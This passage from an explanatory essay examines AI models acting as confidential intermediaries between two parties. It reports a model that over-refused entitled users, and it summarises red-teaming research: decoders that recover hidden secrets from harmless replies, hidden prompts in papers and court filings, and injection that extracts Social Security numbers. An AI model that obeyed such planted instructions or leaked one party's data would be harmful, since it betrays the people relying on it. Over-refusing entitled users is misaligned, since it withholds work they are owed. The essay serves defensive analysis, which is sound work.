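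The exact leakage comes from a formula that Mestel uses for systems with randomness. For each possible answer, the formula takes the highest probability that any secret gives that answer, then adds up these probabilities. As *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) notes, the sum is 1 if nothing leaks and equals the number of possible secrets if everything does. For randomised response at ε = 1, the sum is 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46, so Bob's chance of a correct guess grows at most 1.46-fold, compared with twofold if the secret leaked completely.

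| ε | Model's answer passed on unchanged | Most that one run can leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.32 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.55 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.82 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.93 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.99 bits |

For two parties and one question, this is a poor trade-off. Reducing the leakage by a little under half makes the answer wrong 27% of the time, even if the model is perfect. If the model is right 90% of the time, the parties receive the correct answer only 68% of the time. A regulator could hardly act on an audit with that error rate. At ε = 3, the answer is much more reliable, but almost the whole bit leaks.

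Asking the same question repeatedly undoes the protection, because the ε values of separate runs add up. If the program draws new noise each time, Bob can ask eleven times at ε = 1 and take the majority reply, which will match the model's answer about 95% of the time. The program can prevent this by storing its first noisy reply and returning it whenever the question is repeated.

Noise reduces accuracy far less when the answer is a total over many people. Suppose 10,000 people each answer a sensitive question by randomised response at ε = 1. An analyst can correct for the known error rate, but the estimated number of "yes" answers will typically be off by about 100. If a trusted program instead sees the true answers and adds noise only to the total, the noise only has to hide a change in one person's answer, so an average error of about one is enough for the same ε. Two hospitals could use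 this method to count the patients they share. The noise would hide whether any particular patient was in the count, but not facts about a hospital as a whole, such as roughly how many patients it shares with the other.

### Google's noised totals

Google runs a system of this kind in production to learn how people use its AI features. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a "data expert" model that answers preset questions about private texts, such as what their topic is or whether the user is frustrated. The analyst sees only the totals of these answers, with random noise added. One application sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic.

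Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. A phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use. A key service running in an enclave gives the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in enclaves. There, a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters reads one transcript at a time on AMD processors and assigns it to a topic. Another program limits how much each transcript can add to the totals, computes the totals and applies the noise.

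The limit on contributions is essential because noise that hides a change of 1 would not hide a change of 1,000. After every transcript, the system also resets the software that runs the model. Otherwise, the model could carry information into the next one and let a single person affect many entries in the totals.

The access policy fixes ε and a second parameter, δ, which permits a small additional difference in probability beyond the factor e^ε. It also caps how many times the system may use an upload, and Cheu and colleagues' example allows one use. The key service stores the record of past use with the decryption keys, so an operator who wipes the record to reset the count also destroys the keys and can no longer read the data.

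The policy does not need to fix the prompt or exactly what the model does with each transcript. An analyst could ask the model to look for one particular person, and the noise would still hide that person's contribution. Slides for a 2026 talk by Rakshita Tandon of Google, published by USENIX, summarise this as "Any prompt in, DP histogram out", where DP stands for differential privacy and the histogram is the set of noised totals. The privacy guarantee therefore does not depend on the model, but it does not ensure that the answers are correct. Two parties who want to know that the model answered their agreed question would have to add the model and the prompt to the policy.

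The operator can also submit fake transcripts. Cheu and colleagues describe an attack that shows why every released number needs noise. The system decides how much noise to add by using the 83rd percentile to estimate how many topics a typical transcript covers. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice's transcript covers one topic or two. The attacker mixes it with 82 fakes that cover one topic and 17 that cover two. When the 100 topic counts are sorted, Alice's is the 83rd, so the exact percentile would reveal it. The system therefore adds noise to the percentile too, and calculates it from a separate random sample of the uploads.

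A simpler rule releases a total only if at least *k* devices contributed to it. The same kind of attacker can defeat this rule by supplying *k* − 1 fake devices. Cheu and colleagues plan to offer it only to customers willing to trust the operator.

How much a given ε protects a person depends on what counts as one unit. The 2025 system treated each upload as a separate unit, so someone who uploaded ten transcripts had much weaker protection overall than the stated ε suggests. Tandon's slides give an ε of 1 per user for the step that identifies which topics occur. Under this strict setting, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from any allowance for δ.

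The guarantee still relies on the hardware, and Cheu and colleagues assume that its manufacturer does not collude with Google. They also exclude side channels, which are indirect signals such as the length of encrypted data, the timing of the programs and the pattern of their memory access. A malicious model that could control its own running time might therefore use it to leak information without any added noise.

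Differential privacy can also make free text safer if the noise is added before the text is written. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) group chatbot conversations and extract keywords from each group with differentially private methods, and then use a language model to write summaries. A model given only these keywords cannot reveal more about any conversation than the keywords do, however long its summary is. But this approach needs many conversations, and two research groups with one plan each have no larger set of plans to hide theirs in.

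## Private data showing in ordinary text

If two parties want a reason as well as a verdict, they have to let the model write text. Written reasons can take so many forms that the log₂ *N* limit no longer gives useful protection, so the parties depend on the model to keep each side's data out of what it writes. Current models are good at withholding a secret when asked for it, but much worse at writing as if they had never seen it.

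### How a secret affects unrelated sentences

Because a language model works from its whole context, changing one number in Bob's file can change the probability of every token that follows, even in sentences that have nothing to do with Bob. A text *y* reveals nothing about a secret *x* only if P(*y*|*x*) is the same for every possible *x*. Telling the model not to mention *x* makes texts that contain *x* less likely, but it does not make the probability of every other text the same for all values of *x*.

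Small differences in word choice add up over several replies. Suppose a model uses the word "however" in 60% of its replies when Bob's file mentions a lawsuit and in 40% when it doesn't. If Alice initially thinks a lawsuit is 50% likely, one reply containing the word raises her estimate to 60%. Five replies that all contain it raise her estimate to 88%, even though none of them mentions a lawsuit.

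### Recovering numbers from harmless replies

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a guessing game. A challenger puts a secret into a model's context with an instruction to keep it private. An attacker then sends the model harmless requests and guesses the secret from the replies.

An attacker can prepare by practising on the same model, since anyone with an account can write a similar instruction, insert a secret of their own and collect the replies. Fairoze and colleagues did this with 1,000 random secrets for each model and secret length, then trained a much smaller language model, the decoder, to work out the secret from the replies. When they shuffled the secrets so that they no longer matched the replies, the trained decoders recovered almost nothing, which indicates that the original replies did carry information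 about the secrets.

The tests covered eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The harmless requests worked far better than asking for the secret directly, which failed in all 160 attempts. Those attempts ranged from a polite question to an order to ignore all previous instructions.

| Length of secret | Best results | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Always correct on six of the eight models | 10% |
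| 2 digits | Whole secret in 100% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole secret in 82% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of digits |

The decoders did no better than chance overall on GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast when there were four or more digits. However, they still got the first of eight digits right more than 30% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast.

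The 82% result came from an attack that recovers one digit at a time. If the decoder guesses that the first digit is 7, the attacker asks for random numbers that start with 7, uses the reply to guess the second digit, and so on. This raised the success rate from 44% to 82% on Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 44% to 23% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fairoze and colleagues' figures are for the most successful combination of request and decoder for each model. Most of the successful requests asked for a list of random numbers as long as the secret. Requests for open-ended text, such as a recipe or a quiz, leaked almost nothing. An intermediary model has no reason to print random numbers, so the percentages overstate the risk to two parties who only want an explanation.

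In another test, closer to normal use, Fairoze and colleagues gave six of the models a one-digit secret and 178 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder using a numerical summary of each reply's meaning still identified the secret 61% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, against 10% by chance. On GPT-5.4, a decoder using reply length was right 41% of the time. One digit is very little information, but removing all the figures from an explanation does not remove every trace of a secret figure.

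### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it must protect. For secrets of *N* digits they define it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10^−*N*,

where P(secret) is the share of the *N*-digit numbers in the model's replies that equal the secret. The result is 0 if the secret turns up as often as chance predicts and 1 if it never appears.

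Suppose the secret is 47. A source that picks evenly from 00 to 99 produces 47 about once in every hundred numbers, while a model that protects 47 may never print it. After 200 numbers, about 13 other values will also be missing by chance. After 1,000, 47 will almost certainly be the only value missing. Real models produce some numbers more often than others even without a secret, so the decoder has to learn how often each model normally produces each number.

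The best evidence for this explanation comes from contexts that contained several numbers of the same length, only one of them secret. On the models that leaked, the decoder recovered the secret number far more often than chance, but it did no better than chance on the other numbers. Placing the secret in a long personal file almost eliminated the leak on GPT-5.4 but made no difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

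Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean both put the models in the same order. This mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that resist. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secrets less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more. Suppression therefore better explains which number leaks than how much it leaks.

The wording of the secrecy instruction also made a large difference. The table shows the share of digits the decoder recovered from two-digit secrets; random guessing would get 0.1.

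| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.683 |
| Firm rule, with the secret at the end | 0.467 | 0.491 | 0.712 |
| Standard instruction | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.703 |
| A few words asking for privacy | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.695 |
| Note in a personal memory file | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.656 |

Fairoze and colleagues trained the decoder only on replies written under the standard instruction. This may partly explain the low scores at the bottom, and a decoder trained on the short instruction might do better. It cannot explain the top row for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, where the decoder did better on an instruction it wasn't trained on than on the standard one. For these two models, a more forceful instruction does seem to make the secret easier to recover. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wording made little difference.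 Each score is based on only ten secrets, so the exact values are uncertain.

### Facts about a person

This attack suits numbers because their possible values are limited. To test it on ordinary facts, Fairoze and colleagues used an invented user from CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues. The benchmark tests whether assistants share personal details only where appropriate. Fairoze and colleagues put a random selection from 15 facts about the user into the context of Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the model routine writing tasks. A decoder then predicted whether each fact had been in the context.

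The decoder's score, called its advantage, was the share of facts present in the context that it detected minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reported. It scored 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that read the text and looked for the facts. In one email about the user's productivity at work, both detected a mention of four days' leave to attend court. Only the decoder detected that the user had read two books about adoption, which was in the context but not in the email.

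The decoder's lead over the text-reading judge is smaller than these scores suggest, because the decoder wrongly flagged about a third of the absent facts as present. When its false-alarm rate was lowered to the judge's 2.4%, the decoder detected 14.0% of the present facts, compared with 8.2% for the judge. This shows that unmentioned facts influence the writing, but a rival could not rely on any single guess.

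### What the attacker has to know

The attack on numbers depends on three conditions. The attacker must know how long the secret is, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The instruction must specify the value to protect, since a general request for discretion gives the model no specific number to avoid. The attacker also needs access to the same model, though not to the exact wording of the instruction.

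Two parties who set up an intermediary model usually meet all three conditions. They agree on the model, the prompt and the form of each input before the run, and Bob can train a decoder on his own copy without Alice noticing. Fairoze and colleagues estimate that, at August 2026 prices, the replies needed cost $134 for a two-digit secret on Claude Opus 4.6 and about $5,000 for the digit-by-digit attack on four digits. Bob's main obstacle is that the prompt is fixed in the real run, so he cannot choose the requests, and he sees only one reply.

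An attacker who can also plant instructions can get private data without waiting for accidental signals. Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection to extract complete Social Security numbers from simulated personal assistants running on two of the models.

Fairoze and colleagues discuss defences against the accidental leak but did not test any. A developer could train a model to print a protected number exactly as often as any other, which is feasible when the secret is a short code. For secrets in ordinary language, nobody can list all the texts the model would have to treat equally. They also mention altering the replies slightly or making them all the same length, and leave both for later work.

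### Stories written around a secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model one of 15 secret words, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked it to write a short story. In a separate run, the same model read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

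None of the stories contained its secret word, but the reader chose correctly in 64 to 79% of cases for five of the seven models. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about someone finding an old stringed instrument and tightening its strings. The reader named the exact word within 20 guesses in 14 of 30 trials with Claude Opus 4.6's stories.

Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme or image connected with the word. The reader's score fell from 78% to 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 42% to 9% for GPT-5.4. Scores this far below 50% are still informative, because someone who knows about the effect can pick the other story, which turns 9% into 91%. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided "patience" by writing about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse".

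The stricter instruction did make it much harder to guess a word without a list of candidates. Across all seven models, correct guesses fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2. The instruction therefore protects better against a stranger than against a competitor with a shortlist, who may only want to know which of two products a company is about to launch.

A secrecy instruction was still better than none for most models. When Holtzman and West gave the models a word without asking them to hide it, the reader was right 97 to 100% of the time for four of the five models they compared. The ordinary instruction lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of them, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the reader was right 78% of the time with or without it. The results with numbers were different, probably because a model given a word and asked for a story takes the word as a suggestion, while a model asked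 for random numbers has no such reason to use the secret.

Larger models leaked more. In Meta's Llama family, the versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leak, while the one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion version reached 59%, and the 12- and 27-billion versions were both at 83 to 84%. Parties who choose a larger model for better judgement may get one whose writing reveals more.

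The form of the text also mattered. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. When the models wrote five-paragraph essays on topics of their choice, only one of the five clearly leaked the secret. Asking Llama 4 to concentrate on a decoy word lowered the score for the real secret from 79% to 51%. The same request worked only partly on other models and not at all on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

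The percentages are less precise than they look, because the 420 comparisons per model all come from the same 15 stories. The secret was also almost the only thing in the context. A research plan contains many details, so each one may affect the text less.

### Informing one reader but not another

An explanation sent to both parties should let Alice recognise the part of her plan it refers to without letting Bob reconstruct that part. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this skill with a version of a party game.

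A model is given a category, up to 12 words from it, and told which of those words is the secret. It then writes a hint of at most five words. A partner who knows the secret has to pick out the hint from five decoys that other software produced without knowing the secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the list and the hint has to find the secret. For "hat", the hint "rabbit" works well because the partner will think of a magician, while the eavesdropper may not. Three language models played both the partner and the eavesdropper. Avsian and Heck scaled each role's success so that 0 means guessing and 100 means certainty, and scored each hint by multiplying the partner's success by the eavesdropper's failure.

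| Author of the hint | Partner's success | Eavesdropper's success | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The comparison favours people because Avsian and Heck counted only the best of three human hints for each of 117 secrets, while each model had one attempt at all 1,394. Their prompt also told the models to hint strongly and to single out the secret from the other words, which helps the eavesdropper too. Even so, most models informed the partner about as well as people did, but they gave away far more to the eavesdropper. Asking Gemma to write a second hint based on its first raised its score to 41, because the eavesdropper's success fell by more than half, though the partner's also fell by about a third.

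### Assistants that hold several people's data

Benchmarks with more realistic tasks show that recent models have become much better at not stating secrets outright. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models in the original CIMemories tests wrongly disclosed up to 69% of personal attributes. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model had disclosed about 26% after 48 tasks, and that special training kept this below 5%.

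In the newest results, some models almost never disclose private data openly, but their replies still contain cues that reveal it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants the records of invented people, each with one sensitive attribute such as diabetes, a religion or financial trouble. The assistants then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. A second model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender. *InferPriv* counted a leak if any of five replies gave the attribute away, then subtracted from the leak rate the rate of correct guesses when the attribute was not in the records.

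When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but the reader could still infer it in 25.2% of cases. The reader could infer it in 16.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, each of which named it in less than 1% of cases. In a typical reply, the assistant asked a hotel for a small refrigerator for medication, which pointed to diabetes. The task did not require this request, and the assistant could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without giving a reason.

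Here the instruction reduced the inference rate for GPT-6.1 Sol's replies from 40.8% to 25.2%. More reasoning did not steadily improve the rate, which was 29.4%, 25.2% and 28.6% at low, medium and high effort. Huang and colleagues suggest having another model rewrite each reply to remove such cues, but they have not tested this.

An intermediary model also has to treat several people differently in one conversation. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on guarding confidential material, such as a salary database, that only some users were allowed to see. Other users also asked for it, sometimes falsely claiming permission. The privacy score measures how well a model withheld the material from unauthorised users, and the utility score measures how well it served authorised ones.

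| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved nearly perfect privacy partly by refusing people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, balanced privacy with answering legitimate requests much better. An average privacy score also doesn't show how often a model leaks something. In a closer analysis of a few models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.8 for privacy at the end of the conversations but had leaked something in 36.3% of them.

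Privacy scores generally fell as the conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. This favors the intermediary arrangement, in which the parties submit their data once and cannot ask follow-up questions. That arrangement also avoids the situation tested in *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark of more than 800 attacks in which an outside agent tries to extract data from a user's assistant or manipulate it while the two work on a task together.

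*MAGPIE* (2025) contains 200 negotiations in which each agent has private information that matters to the task and must decide how much of it to share. Every negotiation has a solution if all the information is known. Another advantage of an intermediary model is that it could receive everyone's data and look for that solution without the agents telling each other anything, so only its answer could reveal private information.

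### What a secrecy instruction is worth to two parties

In the patent sale, the seller might want the prompt to say "do not reveal the reserve price of $4.7 million". This instruction names one value and makes it important, and suppression appeared under those conditions. If the parties also ask the model to suggest compromise prices, it may avoid $4.7 million, and a buyer who has practised on the same model may notice the gap. A filter that searches the text for the reserve price would not catch this, because the price is absent.

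Without an instruction to keep the price secret, the model might quote it. It makes sense to include a short instruction that covers the whole file and doesn't repeat the figure, but the seller should not rely on it. Its effect varies with the model, the wording and the task, and only tests can show what it does in a given case.

The parties get a firmer guarantee by restricting what the model can write. They could agree on a list of eight reasons, such as "the price gap is too large" or "the licence terms conflict", and let the model choose one. The choice then reveals at most three bits beyond the verdict, whatever the model does.

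Alternatively, the model could write the buyer's explanation in a separate run, using only the verdict and the buyer's own file. The explanation cannot reveal more about the seller's file than the verdict does, but it will be less useful because it cannot explain what in that file led to the verdict.

If the parties insist on free text based on both files, they can at least try the attack before the real run. They would fill the seller's file with invented prices, collect the explanations and train a decoder on them. If the decoder recovers the prices, the explanations leak. If it fails, a buyer with a better decoder might still succeed.

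## Manipulation by one of the parties

The buyer in the patent sale can write its own file to mislead the model, as well as benefit from anything the model reveals by accident. Most prompt injection comes from outsiders, such as someone who plants an instruction on a web page that an AI assistant will later read. The assistant's operator can block pages it does not trust, but the parties to an intermediary model cannot block each other's files, because the model has to read both to answer the question.

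A dishonest party also knows more than an outsider because it helped choose the model, the prompt and the permitted answers. Nobody on the other side will ever read its file, so it can put instructions to the model there without disguising them.

### What a dishonest party can try

A party that manipulates the model may want to learn the other side's data, bias the verdict, or prevent the model from producing a usable answer. It can attempt any of these by giving the model instructions, false facts or persuasively worded text.

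| Aim | Instruction | False facts | Persuasive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the other side's data | The buyer's file asks the model to quote the reserve price | The buyer claims that the seller has agreed to share the price | The buyer argues that no fair explanation can leave out the price |
| Tilt the verdict | A research plan tells the model to answer "no" | A group claims experiments it never planned | A firm describes careless password storage in reassuring terms |
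| Spoil the run | A file tells the model to use a word the filter will block | A firm submits contradictory versions of its code | A plan dwells on dangers until a cautious model refuses to read on |

A filter that passes only "yes" or "no" limits the first aim to one bit per run but does nothing against the second.

A firm that expects to fail an audit has a reason to spoil the run. The regulator can insist that a failed run count against whoever caused it. To find the cause, the environment could rerun the model on each party's file paired with a harmless invented one. If only the firm's file makes the model fail, the firm is responsible. Reporting who caused the failure can also leak information.

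### Hidden instructions in papers and court filings

Much of the evidence comes from scientific peer review, where some reviewers now rely on AI models and authors stand to gain from favorable reviews. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports on 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. In ten, the instructions were only to give a positive review; in three, to recommend acceptance; and in two, to do both. The other three outlined the whole review, including the trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, since authors can remove such text before posting a manuscript. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a neutral trap would not include a request for praise.

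It is less clear whether these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried one of them and found that the model still listed weaknesses. The model's rating was very high with or without the instruction. Lin saw no effect when the reviewer's own prompt asked for criticism, but also cites an experiment in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

Lin also cites a success rate of 98.6%, but this figure seems to measure how often hidden text can add a citation to a review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, reports that when hidden text asked for a particular random citation, the citation appeared in 98.6% of the AI-written reviews on average. Models evidently follow hidden text very often when the request is harmless, but this is weak evidence of how often they would change a verdict.

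In a lawsuit, the opponent and the court receive the same document, and both may use AI to read it. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers over a line of white text in their client's petition instructing any AI system to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the court's own AI system, Galileu, raised an alert and blocked the text. The judge concluded that the lawyers had targeted whichever AI the employer or the court might use. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reports that the lawyers deny this and say they wanted to protect their client from the AI's mistakes.

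Brazilian judges have since punished lawyers in at least two other cases. PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) describes fines of 32,800 reais in the state of Paraíba in June. Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer 5,000 reais. These cases include only attempts that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them how many succeeded.

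Developers' own tests show that the success of an injection depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer's screen with extended reasoning and no added safeguards. With up to 200 attempts, the figure rose to 78.6%. No attack succeeded in a coding environment. Neither test resembles a comparison of two private files, but repetition still matters here because Bob can make many attempts on his own copy before his single attempt in the real run.

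### Changing the verdict through wording alone

A party can also influence a verdict without instructing the model. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers repeatedly rewrote a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing its methods, data or results. This succeeded in 75.1% of cases across three reviewer models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. Changes to the related-work discussion and the analysis were particularly effective. Sometimes the reviewer stopped criticising a weakness that was still there. In another study, rewriting raised scores by 0.45 points.

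No filter can treat a rewritten abstract or repositioned related work as an attack. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) points out that such edits are normal academic practice and need no special tools. Some also make a paper clearer, which a reader should reward.

The same AI reviewers can miss changes in substance. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which Dycke and Gurevych made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 versions, the edits broke the link between the evidence and a claim. The edits in the other 540 did not affect soundness. The reviewers' scores for the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Other researchers obtained favourable AI reviews for manuscripts that reported experiments nobody had carried out.

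These results are discouraging for Schneier's question about which of two business plans is the riskier investment. A gain of one point in ten matters little if one plan is plainly worse, but it could decide a close comparison. The company that rehearsed more, or hired the better writer, would then win without having the safer plan. The parties could ask for every plan in the same short template, with figures in fixed places. That would leave less room for style, but also for whatever makes the plans different.

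### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

An AI system that reads two opposing parties' files is already in commercial use. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers disputes outside the courts, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. It was trained on more than 1,500 earlier awards, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

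The parties first submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises each submission, and the party that made it can correct the summary. The AI then summarises the whole case, and both parties may comment on that summary. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the comments, and directs the AI to analyse the main issues and draft an award. The arbitrator revises the draft and issues the final decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties see the case summaries but not the analysis or the draft award.

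This procedure gives a party a fair chance to notice if its best argument is missing from the case summary. If an instruction or a persuasive passage affects only the later analysis, only the arbitrator can catch it. The arbitrator's chance of doing so depends on how closely they read the original filings, because relying on the summaries means relying on the model that wrote them.

Another protection in arbitration is that each side receives the other's filings and can search them for hidden text. Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026), in *Prompt Injection*, advise lawyers to do this before any AI reads an opponent's document. They also suggest that the parties agree at the start on what will happen if someone finds a manipulated file. Two research groups that use an intermediary model to keep their plans secret from each other can agree on the consequences, but neither can search the other's files.

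In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced the Resolution Simulator, which lets one party rehearse on its own by giving it a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. The law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) recommends using it to test a submission and organising documents so that the AI can read them easily. Although this is ordinary preparation, like lawyers practising on colleagues, it provides the same kind of feedback that allowed researchers to raise AI reviewers' scores without improving the papers.

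### Why detection is a weak defence here

Publishers can catch white text by comparing the text extracted from a file with the rendered page, a check Lin recommends for journals. It would help little with an AI intermediary, because a dishonest party can write its instruction in ordinary black text.

A second model can instead look for hidden instructions, whatever the colour of their text. Wang and colleagues describe a detector that caught many of them and brought the scores back towards normal, but did worse once attackers adapted to it. Developers can also train a model to resist attacks. SafeReview trains its reviewer against progressively stronger attacks, and this reviewer held up better than one trained against a fixed set of attacks, though only against the attackers in the test.

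*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, gives a reason to distrust good results from fixed tests. They attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Two parties who test their detector on a list of known attacks would repeat the mistake of relying on a fixed test. A detector still helps against a careless opponent, but the parties need other defences against a determined one.

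### Leaving no room for an instruction

An input constraint works whatever the attacker writes if the permitted format has no room for a sentence. The millionaires' integers, eight-digit customer numbers and choices from a list of twenty research methods all meet this condition. Shumailov and colleagues suggest defining the permitted inputs as a regular language, a set of texts that a simple pattern describes exactly, and checking inputs against it in a separate enclave.

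A company name is a harder case because a field that allows 60 characters for long names also allows a short instruction. The code could restrict the alphabet or accept only names in a public register. The register check would exclude almost every sentence, but also every customer not listed in it. Pictures and complete documents offer even more room for manipulation. Wang and colleagues report that altered figures alone changed AI reviewers' scores in one benchmark, so parties who don't need pictures should exclude them.

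If the two research groups describe their projects only by choosing from lists of topics and methods, neither can insert instructions to the model. But they also can't give the free-text descriptions they needed a model to judge, which is a severe drawback.

### Passing on only what the task needs

Data minimisation protects the victim's file instead of restricting the attacker's. Bagdasarian and colleagues (2024), a Google team that included several of the TCME's designers, built it into their AirGapAgent system. They imagined an assistant that knows a lot about its user and must deal with outsiders, for example to book a restaurant table. An outsider can invent a situation in which disclosure seems appropriate, such as a medical emergency that requires the user's health records.

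AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's data and the original task, but never the outsider's messages, and selects the facts the task requires. The second talks to the outsider and has only those facts. A story about an emergency can still convince the second model, but it can't reveal health records it was never given. In the team's tests, a single message of this kind cut the share of data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra assistant from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97%. The models tested are now more than two years old, but the separation doesn't depend on how well the second model resists persuasion.

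*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) extends the idea to assistants that negotiate with other agents. Its method makes the user's data less specific where the task allows, and translates the other side's free text into a fixed protocol for the task before the assistant reads it. This translation is in effect an input constraint that a model helps to apply.

In the patent sale, a first model could reduce the seller's file to a reserve price without seeing anything from the buyer. The seller could run this step in its own office and check the result before submitting it. The buyer's instructions could then extract only that number.

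Some tasks don't require giving the model both parties' private data. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) built a system that prepares people for a negotiation one at a time. It talks to one participant about a dispute between flatmates and never receives the others' preferences, so nothing that participant writes can make it reveal them. But the system can only prepare people for a meeting, and somebody still has to compare what they want.

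### Settling the steps before reading the data

When both files must be compared, the best protection is to limit what each piece of untrusted text can affect. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that does this for AI assistants. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. Another model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It cannot take any action and may return only the type of value the program specifies, such as a date. An interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the program. It labels every value with its origin and who may see it, and checks these labels before each action.

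An instruction in an email cannot add a step to the program, because the program is written before any model reads the email. It can still corrupt a value, for instance by making the second model return the wrong date. The labels help in some of these cases. A rule can stop the program from sending a confidential document to an address that came from an untrusted source.

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which assistants carry out office tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. CaMeL completed 77% of its tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an assistant without the defence. Much of the difficulty comes from planning tasks before seeing the data they involve. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tried the approach on models that operate a screen, where the plan must include branches for everything that might appear. The approach kept at most 57% of the performance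 of the best models. The paper also found that an attacker can change what is on the screen to push the program into the wrong branch, without altering the plan.

This approach suits an intermediary better than a general assistant. The two parties know in advance the one question they will ask, so they can agree on the program before either submits data.

### Two customer lists, one with an instruction

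Suppose two firms are considering a joint advertising campaign and want to know how many customers they share. They write customer names differently, so they need a model to match them. Firm A's list contains Northgate Dental, Hall & Sons Bakery, Kestrel Logistics and Moor Street Garage. Firm B's list contains North Gate Dental Practice, Hall and Sons (bakers) and Bridge Hotel, and its fourth row is an instruction to the model. The correct answer is 2, because the dental practice and the bakery are on both lists.

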